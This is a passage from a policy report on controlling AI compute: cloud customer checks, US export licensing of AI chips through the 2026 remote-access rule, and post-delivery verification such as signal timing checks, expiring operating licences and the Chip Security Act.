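A flag should therefore start an inquiry. The operator might ask the chatbot tenant to demonstrate its product and provide some evidence of its users, and refuse it extra chips until it answers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also slow a customer's access or limit certain workloads during a review. If the customer gives a false explanation or none at all, the operator can close the account and tell the authorities. Forged identity papers would justify doing so immediately.

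An honest chatbot company could lose its own customers if the operator shut it down for a week by mistake. The contract should give the company a quick appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

Providers may also be too lenient because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to police. Heim and colleagues worry most about cases where the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm or close financial partners, and suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections. Egan and Heim describe a precedent in banking, where US regulators failed to enforce reporting duties from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

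### Resellers and split workloads

A cloud customer can pass every check and then rent its chips to someone else. The operator would see only one approved customer with steady use. The operator can forbid undisclosed subletting, require resellers to run the same checks and ask for their customer lists, but each layer of resale adds another declaration to verify.

Customers can also divide their work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. In banking, breaking up transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit is called structuring. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that dividing the work this way would be difficult for the largest AI models. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold were just above current models, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers and go unnoticed by all of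 them.

That argument has weakened. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer training methods, in which groups of chips communicate less often, make splitting "significantly more feasible", though it describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain. The argument also never covered smaller limits. A company that wanted 800 H100s would need only two unconnected operators with 400 each.

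Providers could compare customer lists to find such cases. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. It would work well if the customer gave both companies the same tax number or named the same owner, but would fail if the customer used a different shell company and front man at each. US antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can share, although the authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats.

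### The 2024 US proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and networks) to verify their customers' identities. The proposal stems from a 2021 executive order that told the department to propose rules for verifying foreign account holders (Federal Register text, reproduced by Justia, 2024). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the checks would extend to beneficial owners and that foreign resellers would also have to carry them out. US providers would be responsible for their resellers' compliance, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*.

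Under the proposal, cloud providers would also have to report to the government whenever a foreign customer trained a large model, as Allison and Triolo (2024) describe in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. The reports would include the expected amount of computing, the dates and the customer's security practices. The government could order a provider to close an account or refuse to open one. Allison and Triolo doubted that providers could verify everything they had to report, and expected them to rely on what customers told them about matters such as past security breaches.

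The proposal seems never to have become law. The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments until 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo reported that officials wanted a final rule by the end of that year. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the government had also rescinded the 2023 executive order behind the training reports. It has since used export law instead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules. But the November 2026 rule requires chip suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant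 Computing Power* (2026).

### Privacy and small customers

Foreign governments had reason to dislike the 2024 proposal. Records of when a company trains models, and on how many chips, can reveal its commercial plans even if nobody reads its data. Allison and Triolo mention a group of French experts who warned their president that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep the records and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Reports on customers in allied countries would go to the customer's own government. The operator should state in its contracts that it uses metering data for these checks, because privacy law may not let it reuse personal data collected only for billing.

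Small companies have a different objection, which is the burden of compliance. A start-up that wants eight chips for a week can't spend a month documenting its owners, and a small cloud company can't hire a compliance department as easily as Microsoft can. The 2024 proposal would have applied identity checks to every foreign customer, however small. Egan and Heim preferred light checks for everyone and full investigation only above the threshold. They concede that some models needing little computing already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and leave those to other safeguards.

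The operator could follow the same approach at its own scale, for example by checking identity and payment for every tenant but tracing ownership only above 16 chips. It would have to count chips across all accounts with the same known owner, or a large customer could avoid the ownership check by opening several small accounts.

### Vetted access to model capabilities

Some AI developers now open restricted model capabilities, such as advanced cybersecurity work, only to approved users. Like a cloud company, the developer checks who the applicant is and why they want the capability, but it can learn far more afterwards. If it runs the model on servers it controls and its terms allow monitoring, it can compare the user's requests with the declared purpose and refuse a single request without closing the account. A cloud company may know that a tenant is running inference, but not what anyone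 is asking the model. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies couldn't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

The developer can't reliably tell from a user's requests what the user intends. A request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them, and an approved user can pass the answers to someone else. If the operator ran the closed model on its own machines, the developer wouldn't see the requests at all unless the operator agreed to share its logs.

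## Releasing chips under export licences

The US export licence is the largest working example of conditional release. The Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse an AI chip sale, approve it on conditions or allow it without a licence, and its authority still applies once the chip is abroad. A foreign owner may need the bureau's permission to send the chip to another country (a reexport) or to pass it to someone else in the same country (an in-country transfer).

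Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Norwegian company could therefore buy H100s for a site in Norway without a licence, but a Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary could not.

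When a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the bureau's review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the bureau refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Case-by-case review has no such presumption, and the bureau weighs the facts of each application.

### The January 2026 rule for China

The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must be under the 21,000 TPP ceiling, have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. AMD's MI325X is just under the ceiling, at 20,919 TPP according to the National Law Review.

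The Bureau of Industry and Security asks the exporter for nine certifications in return.

| Subject | What the exporter supplies | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Units shipped to US customers, performance figures, reasons for any change in specification | Exporter's records |
| US supply | Data showing that the sale delays no US order and takes no factory capacity from US customers | Exporter's records and forecasts |
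| Share sent to China | Evidence that China and Macau get at most half as much computing power as US customers | Exporter's records |
| Military and weapons use | Confirmation that there is none | Mostly the buyer |
| Customer checks | Description of the buyer's procedures | The buyer |
| Remote users | List of users from eight places, including China | The buyer |
| Rented computing | Verification that the buyer will keep prohibited users away from the chips and from algorithms trained on them | The buyer |
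| Site security | Description of physical protection | Mostly the buyer |
| Performance test | Name of the laboratory, then its certificate | The laboratory |

Three of these depend on the exporter's own records, and five depend largely on what the buyer tells the exporter. Only the last involves an outside laboratory, which examines the chip but not the buyer.

The 50% ceiling applies to each product separately and covers everything shipped since US customers first received the product. If a company had delivered a million H200s in the United States by the date of its application, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The ceiling rises with US sales, so it will stop rising once American buyers move on to newer chips. The supply condition could limit exports earlier, because the exporter can't fill a Chinese order if that would delay an American one, even one for a different advanced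 chip.

The rule's easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments from any other country still face a presumption of denial, including those sent directly from Taiwan, where the contract chipmaker TSMC makes the H200. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, the arrangement also puts a 25% tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China. Because every shipment under the arrangement passes through the United States, the laboratory can take its sample there before the chips leave.

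A Chinese company also gets the easier review only for chips it will use in China or Macau. If it wants H200s for a data centre in Norway, the presumption of denial still applies. This is odd if the aim is to monitor the chips, since American officials could presumably visit a data centre in Norway more easily than one in China.

The bureau can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses the easier review until it names another. This kind of revocation is useful because the bureau can act against the laboratory without anyone having to prove that a particular certificate was false, but it does not affect chips already in China.

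The exporter submits the certifications through the bureau's online system and must keep its records for five years. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that each form would take 29.7 minutes. That estimate can't include the time it takes to collect ownership lists, security descriptions and test results from companies on two continents.

### What the bureau approved and what arrived

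Most of the approved chips seem not to have reached mainland China. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports House Foreign Affairs Committee figures showing that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the bureau approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. NVIDIA got permission to send 75,000 H200s to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD to send similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The disclosure still listed these orders as "not shipped".

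Alibaba and Tencent are also on the US Department of War's list of Chinese military companies. The exporter's certification that no military user is involved uses export law's definition of a military user, and the bureau evidently didn't think that being on the list settled whether a company met that definition. A model developer that writes "no military customers" into a contract should say which definition it means.

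In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries arrived in August under import licences that China itself was granting case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 in the committee's figures.

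Republic World, citing Reuters, reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips in Hong Kong had already reached China.

NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, not just the H200. The figure probably excludes most of the stock in Hong Kong, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, far below the normal price.

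On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping these AI chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing had been restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors.

Chinese policy was therefore probably the main obstacle for chips that already had American approval. As a result, the January conditions have had little testing in practice. The buyers have had few of the chips, and only for a few months, so nobody can yet say whether their customer checks keep military users out.

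### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

The January rule covers sales to China. The worldwide AI Diffusion Rule would have set conditions based on the country, the amount of computing and the security measures the buyer accepted, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes.

It also allowed some purchases without an individual licence. A customer could buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without one. The hypothetical operator could have bought all 800 of its chips that way and another 899 in the same year. Operators of larger data centres could apply to become validated end users. The government would vet the operator once, and suppliers could then ship to it without a new licence each time.

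The bureau announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In guidance that month, it advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely, according to the National Law Review. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the operator's 100 servers would need roughly one megawatt, and the guidance would hardly have applied to the operator.

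The Bureau of Industry and Security published its interim final rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. An interim final rule takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. This one formally removed the validated end-user programme for data centres, the country tiers and the control on weights. Pre-approval survives only for the United Arab Emirates, where Holland & Knight note that the new licence requirement has an exception for deals between approved companies. An operator in Norway has no similar approval to show, so each new supplier has to vet it again.

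### The 12 million TPP limit

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule limits companies from restricted countries to 12,000,000 TPP, so its effect depends on how the bureau calculates TPP.

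A chip's TPP is two times the number of multiply-accumulate operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. The factor of two counts each operation's multiplication and addition separately. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

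The National Law Review worked out how much of each kind of hardware takes a data centre over the limit.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

If the operator rents 400 H100s at each of its two linked sites to one Chinese-owned tenant, the total is 12,665,600 TPP, and the operator would have to withhold 43 chips to stay within the limit. Newer chips use up the allowance much faster. If the tenant already rents the 400 H100s at one site, the operator could add at most 157 B200s.

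Only computing for companies from restricted countries counts towards the limit. The operator could own 10,000 chips and rent them all to Norwegian tenants without approaching it, provided those tenants weren't training or supplying models for a Chinese company. Because TPP measures speed, the limit doesn't obviously depend on how long a tenant rents the chips. On that reading, renting 758 H100s for one day would cross the limit, while renting 700 for a year would not, even though the second tenant does far more computing.

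The limit of 12 million TPP is also small compared with what the bureau has allowed into China. A licence for 75,000 H200s covers about 1.19 billion TPP, 99 times as much. The comparison is inexact, because the limit is the point at which a data centre's supplier must apply for a licence, which the bureau may grant.

Linked sites count together, so the operator could not get its sites counted separately just by giving each a different company name if jobs still moved between them. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing they supply to restricted-country customers from the rest, and list how sites are added up among the issues worth raising with the bureau.

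### The older 50% test

Staying under 12 million TPP may not avoid the need for a licence, because a 2023 control requires one for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In November 2026 the bureau said this includes sales where such a company is the purchaser or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing.

This could catch the operator if it rented one whole site to a Chinese-owned tenant. The tenant would have only 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the new limit, but it would be the only user at that site. If the bureau counted both linked sites as one data centre, the tenant would have exactly half, and the test requires more than half. The wording quoted by Holland & Knight refers only to "the data center", so the operator can't be sure the bureau would count the sites together. Giving the tenant 200 chips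 at each site would be safer.

The difference also affects the chance of getting a licence. Applications under the new limit get case-by-case review. Direct sales to companies from restricted countries generally face a presumption of denial, according to Katten, and the bureau could treat a sale the same way if it regards the sale as made for such a company.

### What the seller has to obtain, say and keep

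A seller that ships to the operator without a licence has to keep a record of what it learns about the operator's checks on its tenants. The bureau expects the seller to produce this information later if asked, so the operator's assurance over the phone is not enough.

An honest operator may have trouble supplying this information. Its contracts may promise tenants confidentiality, and a seller that also runs a cloud business could be their competitor. Yet the rule counts missing information against the seller, whatever the reason. An independent auditor's report might solve this by giving each tenant's country of ultimate ownership and amount of computing, but not its name, though it is uncertain whether the bureau would accept such a report.

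The seller's warning to the operator about later changes of use must be in writing. In it, according to Jones Day, the seller must also tell the operator that whoever uses or transfers the chips for the restricted purpose has to obtain the licence. The warning makes it harder for the operator to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

This later duty depends on the bureau's unusual definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one. Such a change needs the bureau's authorisation even when the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, as when the operator rents another 400 chips to a Chinese-owned tenant. According to WilmerHale, the requirement can apply to anyone who holds the chips, including a data centre that had no part in importing them.

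Katten advise operators to write contracts that ban prohibited use and resale and let the operator audit and suspend tenants. They also advise operators to track the computing that each group of related customers receives, and suggest that lenders make compliance a condition of financing. A bank could then have its own reason to ask who the operator's tenants are, and a breach might put the loan at risk as well as the next delivery of chips.

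Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which, counting calendar days, end on 17 February 2027. Under the rule, operators that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". WilmerHale object that the rule doesn't identify the existing prohibition that these licences would lift. An operator without a licence can't easily tell whether continuing would break the law or only make it harder to buy more chips. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

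### Five countries with a licence for every buyer

The November rule goes further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher. It requires a licence for the chips themselves, whoever rents them. If the operator's sites were in Malaysia, its supplier would need a licence even if every tenant were a local hospital.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must report each transaction to the bureau the following month. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs authorisation if it supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

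When it reviews applications, the bureau will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation with American officials. It has also said it may act against governments that tolerate evasion, with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An honest operator in such a country could lose access to chips because of others' conduct, even if its own attestations are good.

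The remote-access rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. The National Law Review points out that the rule's text doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same amount of computing there. American inspectors and courts could at least reach those chips easily.

### Disputes over the November rule

The most serious legal dispute is whether the bureau may regulate remote access. Its earlier advice suggested that it could not. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale thinks it is therefore unclear whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule.

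The bureau's case is stronger for exports than for later rentals. Export law plainly covers a seller's export of a chip, and the government already sets conditions on what buyers may do with exported goods. But when the Norwegian operator rents its lawfully bought chips to a new tenant, the bureau has to call the rental a transfer of the chips, although the tenant never possesses them.

Companies also dispute the bureau's claim that the 2023 control always covered sales where a Chinese company was the main remote user. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The bureau urges companies that broke the control to report themselves. For a company that relied on the earlier advice, reporting may earn leniency but could also mean conceding an interpretation that a court might reject. Katten recommend speaking to a lawyer before doing so.

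The exception for recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content, is also confusing. The rule's text exempts a data centre that provides computing exclusively for these systems, if the supplier reports the arrangement. But according to the preamble, which explains the rule, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advise anyone planning to use the exception to confirm first that it is available.

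Even if the exemption holds, the operator would struggle to verify that a tenant qualifies. A tenant loses the exemption if its system generates new text, images or software. A recommender involves both training and inference, so the operator can't tell from its meters whether the tenant is also running a chatbot. The operator would rely mainly on the tenant's declaration, which the tenant would have a strong commercial reason to make.

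### How a false declaration could still pass

CNAS recounted a Malaysian case, based on reports rather than a court's finding, in which a smuggler's shell company moved 2,400 chips to China after an inspection. The smuggler would face more obstacles now, though the case also shows where the new checks wouldn't help.

Today the reseller would need a licence because the chips were going to Malaysia. The bureau could ask who owned the buyer, where its money came from and why a new company needed so many chips. If the buyer claimed an American parent to get the exemption, the reseller would have to include the deal in its monthly report. Someone could then check that claim against company records.

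The remote-access checks would help much less. They concern who will rent the computing, and this buyer didn't intend to rent it to anyone. It could submit excellent customer procedures and a short list of invented local tenants. The checks don't cover the declaration that mattered, which was that the chips would stay in Malaysia.

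## Checking and controlling chips after delivery

After delivery, a chip seller can send an inspector to the operator's sites, compare the chips with a list of serial numbers, or send each chip a signal and time its reply. Any of these checks might reveal diversion, but a diverted chip keeps working unless a built-in mechanism stops it.

### Inspections and serial numbers

A site visit is the most direct check. An inspector could probably check the operator's 100 servers in a day or two, but governments can't visit every customer. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers visits effective but recommends saving them for high-risk exports because they take a lot of labour. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was short of money and had outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that the $450 million requested for its next budget would fully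 fix this. Private auditors could do some of the visits, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

A video tour is cheaper but easier to fake. The operator could stage it or generate the footage with AI. An auditor can make faking harder by giving instructions during the call, such as asking staff to open a particular rack and read out a serial number.

The auditor also needs a list to check those numbers against. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank IAPS, discusses a central registry that would record each chip's identifier, buyer and location. Mobile networks already use a similar registry to refuse phones reported stolen. Blacklisting would be less effective for chips, because a smuggler can still run a blacklisted chip in a private data centre, whereas a phone is little use without a network.

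Records can still help investigators after a diversion. In November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers with NVIDIA Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. That gave investigators a customer to question, but only after someone had found the servers.

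Printed serial numbers are weak evidence by themselves. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers relabel chips before shipping them to China. An inspector can get around this by requesting a remote attestation from each chip, because its signature identifies the chip even if the label has been changed.

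### Timing a signed reply

The same signature can help show where a chip is without a visit. Satellite positioning is unreliable for this. IAPS reports that equipment costing as little as $200 can fake a GPS signal, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the real signal often can't get through a data centre's walls.

The alternative is to use landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and times the signed reply. It then checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

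Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half the measured time counts towards the distance:

distance ≤ 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

For an operator in Norway, a reply to Oslo within 10 milliseconds would rule out China but wouldn't prove that the chip was in Norway, since Copenhagen and Berlin are also within 1,000 km of Oslo. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, so a seller usually couldn't tell which building a chip was in.

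The closer the landmark is to the place the seller wants to rule out, the faster the reply must be. These are approximate distances to the nearest part of mainland China or the island of Hainan.

| Landmark | Distance to China | Slowest reply that rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 4,750 km | 47 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,870 km | 18 ms |
| Hanoi | 135 km | 1.3 ms |

A chip that is really in Norway can easily pass the check, and the check should be practical in Malaysia with a well-placed landmark. In Hanoi, the chip's signing time alone could use up the 1.3 milliseconds.

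### Delays, relays and faster routes

Most replies take longer than the distance requires. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the landmark, but the cable takes a 450 km route. The signal spends 4.5 milliseconds in the fibre on the round trip, and routers and signing add 1.5 milliseconds, for a total of 6. That time shows only that the chip is within 600 km, which is twice the real distance. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the delay from network congestion.

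A dishonest owner can delay the reply further, but this only makes the chip seem more distant. A seller who demands proof that the chip is within a certain distance would not get it and would question the owner. Delay helps a cheat more if the seller tries to calculate the chip's exact position, because slowing some replies more than others could shift the result.

A relay doesn't help a smuggler much either. A small computer left in Norway could forward the landmark's message to a chip in Shanghai, about 8,000 km from Oslo, but the round trip would still take at least 80 milliseconds by fibre.

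IAPS warns that a well-equipped cheat could use dark fibre, which is spare cable without the usual congestion and routing delays. A seller that bases its estimate on ordinary internet speeds could then underestimate the distance. For example, it might take a 10-millisecond reply to mean 500 km when a chip on a private cable could be 900 km away. The 1,000 km limit for that reply time still holds, because light travels no faster in dark fibre than in ordinary fibre. Radio links and newer hollow fibres can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a seller worried about those would need to allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. A check from Oslo would then need a reply within about 31 milliseconds to rule out China, which should still be easy for a chip in Norway.

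If the seller subtracts time for signing, it has to be sure the chip can't sign any faster. Subtracting four milliseconds for a signature that takes one would make the limit 300 km too small.

The more serious attack is to copy the chip's private key. A smuggler could put the key on a computer in Norway, which would answer quickly while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by keys. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

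An owner can also disconnect the chips. A registry would show which ones had stopped responding, and the seller could then ask for a video tour or send an inspector. Avellar recommends this combination, with timing checks first and visits kept for anomalies. But chips can't respond while they are in boxes, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. The seller should set a deadline for every chip's first response after delivery. Otherwise, the seller might assume that chips that never reached the operator's racks were just waiting to be installed.

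### What exists now

Researchers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, according to Transformer. IAPS thinks a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, because the chips can already sign messages. Someone would still have to maintain secure landmarks near all the places that matter.

The largest product in use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors the condition and location of a customer's chips. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an optional service. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was generally available for free.

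On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would make the software compulsory for some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI, so that the Commerce Department can audit where their chips are. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The hypothetical operator would probably have to install the software, because it rents out AI chips and is outside the United States.

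NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that figure doesn't show how well the software detects smuggling. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a TechCrunch report that the software sends no data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that NVIDIA confirmed the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. Smugglers also have no reason to install it. It mainly lets honest operators document where their chips are, which makes operators who can't do so easier to spot.

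### Operating licences that expire

A location check can show the seller that a chip may be missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Under a renewable operating licence, the chip would work fully only while it held a current permission signed by the seller or another licensing body, and would slow down or stop when the permission ran out. The licensing body could require a successful location check before each renewal.

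Suppose a chip's licence lasts 90 days. A chip stolen on the day of renewal runs for 90 more days, and one stolen on day 60 runs for 30. If theft is equally likely on any day, the average is 45 days. These figures assume that the smuggler can't break the lock and that the seller doesn't renew the licence by mistake. If the smuggler passes a location check by faking the chip's location, the chip gets another 90 days.

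A shorter licence reduces the exposure but makes an honest operator more likely to lose service through somebody else's fault. With 30-day licences, the operator's 800 chips would need about 9,700 renewals a year instead of 3,200. Software can handle that number, but a long outage at the licensing server could stop every chip. Renewing two weeks early gives some protection, but if the new 90 days begin only when the old licence ends, a chip stolen just after renewal could run for 104 days.

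Calendar limits also need a clock that the chip's owner can't turn back. CNAS describes an offline version that avoids this need by counting operations instead of days. An H100 running at full speed does about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a licence for that many would last 90 days of continuous use at full speed or 180 days at half speed. A stolen chip sitting idle in a smuggler's warehouse would use up none of its licence, so the seller could be confident about how much computing the chip had left but not about when the smuggler would use it.

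That amount could still be large. If the 2,400 chips in the reported Malaysian case had been H100s with fresh 90-day licences, they could have done up to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a little under a fifth of the level in President Biden's reporting rule. The smuggler would also keep any model trained before the chips stopped.

Licences would be useful even without smuggling, because sellers could refuse to renew them until owners install security updates, as CNAS notes. But the lock would need significant hardening to resist someone with physical access to the chip and plenty of time to break it.

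### Guarantees built into the hardware

An operating licence controls only whether a chip runs, but a more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would control what the chip does. Ammann and Dalrymple's extra processor, which would prove facts about a model without revealing it, belongs to this line of work. The processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, inspect the work going into the chip and allow only what the agreed rules permitted. The guarantees would be flexible because the parties could update the rules after sale.

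One possible rule would limit how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that could enforce such a limit on connections between chips. CNAS proposes a limit on fast communication, which the exporter could adjust later. If the operator's chips could exchange data quickly only in groups of 50, they could still run chatbots for many tenants, but training one large model across all 800 would be much slower. The protection would weaken as developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

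The customer would also want a say in the updates, because a seller that could change the rules alone might later block the use the customer bought the chips for. The contract could require both companies to sign any new rule, though a government that wanted to tighten controls quickly might not accept that.

This is still a research proposal, and even the programme Ammann and Dalrymple want would leave industry to finish the design. A seller could ask for timed replies much sooner, because the chips already have the functions this requires.

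### Easier export terms for secure chips

Chip companies have little commercial reason to add features that restrict their customers. Governments could give them one by making secure chips easier to export. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas on exempting chips with hardware that limits the training of large models. CNAS has recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of features that would protect chips from new restrictions.

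rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* turned this into draft rule text. It started from the AI Diffusion Rule's annual allowance of about 1,700 H100s per company. In countries where diversion seemed more likely, including Malaysia and Singapore, ordinary chips would get a lower limit of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the old limit. If the operator were in Malaysia, it could buy its 800 chips in one year if they were certified, but would need four years if they weren't.

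To get the certificate, the manufacturer would have to show either that officials could regularly confirm the chips hadn't gone to a forbidden destination, or that the chips became much less useful for forbidden purposes. The protection would also have to resist tampering or show signs of it, and be costly to defeat. One approval would cover every identical chip, and the bureau could revoke it if the protection failed. The plan would not open sales to China or Russia, because their governments might have the means to break the protection.

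The lower limit would not do much by itself. A smuggler who wanted 2,400 chips would need 12 shell companies instead of two. Each would cost a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with the chips' value of about $60 million at the proposal's prices. The limit would help mainly by creating more buyers and orders for someone to notice. The security features matter more, because they would still work after a shell company had passed the paperwork checks.

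rebuilding.tech argues that the plan carries little risk because it only tightens the rules. If a certified feature turned out to be easy to defeat, exports would be no freer than before. That was a good argument in early 2025, but the allowance it relied on has gone. Letting certified chips into Malaysia without a licence would now loosen the rules, and a broken lock would let through chips that officials would otherwise have reviewed. The bureau could reduce this risk by keeping the licence requirement and treating a working location check as a point in the applicant's favour.

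### The Chip Security Act

Members of both US parties introduced the main bill on location checks, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs to keep them out of*. Exporters would also have to report diversion or tampering. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* says the Senate bill could allow larger or more flexible shipments of chips that meet the requirements, which is a version of the conditional approach.

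The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it doesn't require companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off, and it accepts some existing security practices. The Commerce Department would have a year to write reporting rules and could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

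By November, the draft let companies comply through data centre inspections, company attestations or timed signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America. These options differ greatly in strength. An unchecked attestation is only a declaration, and the Malaysian smuggler would presumably have signed one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that signals are the hardest option to evade and that a Washington research centre found them the cheapest. A seller could require signals from the operator even if the law accepted an attestation.

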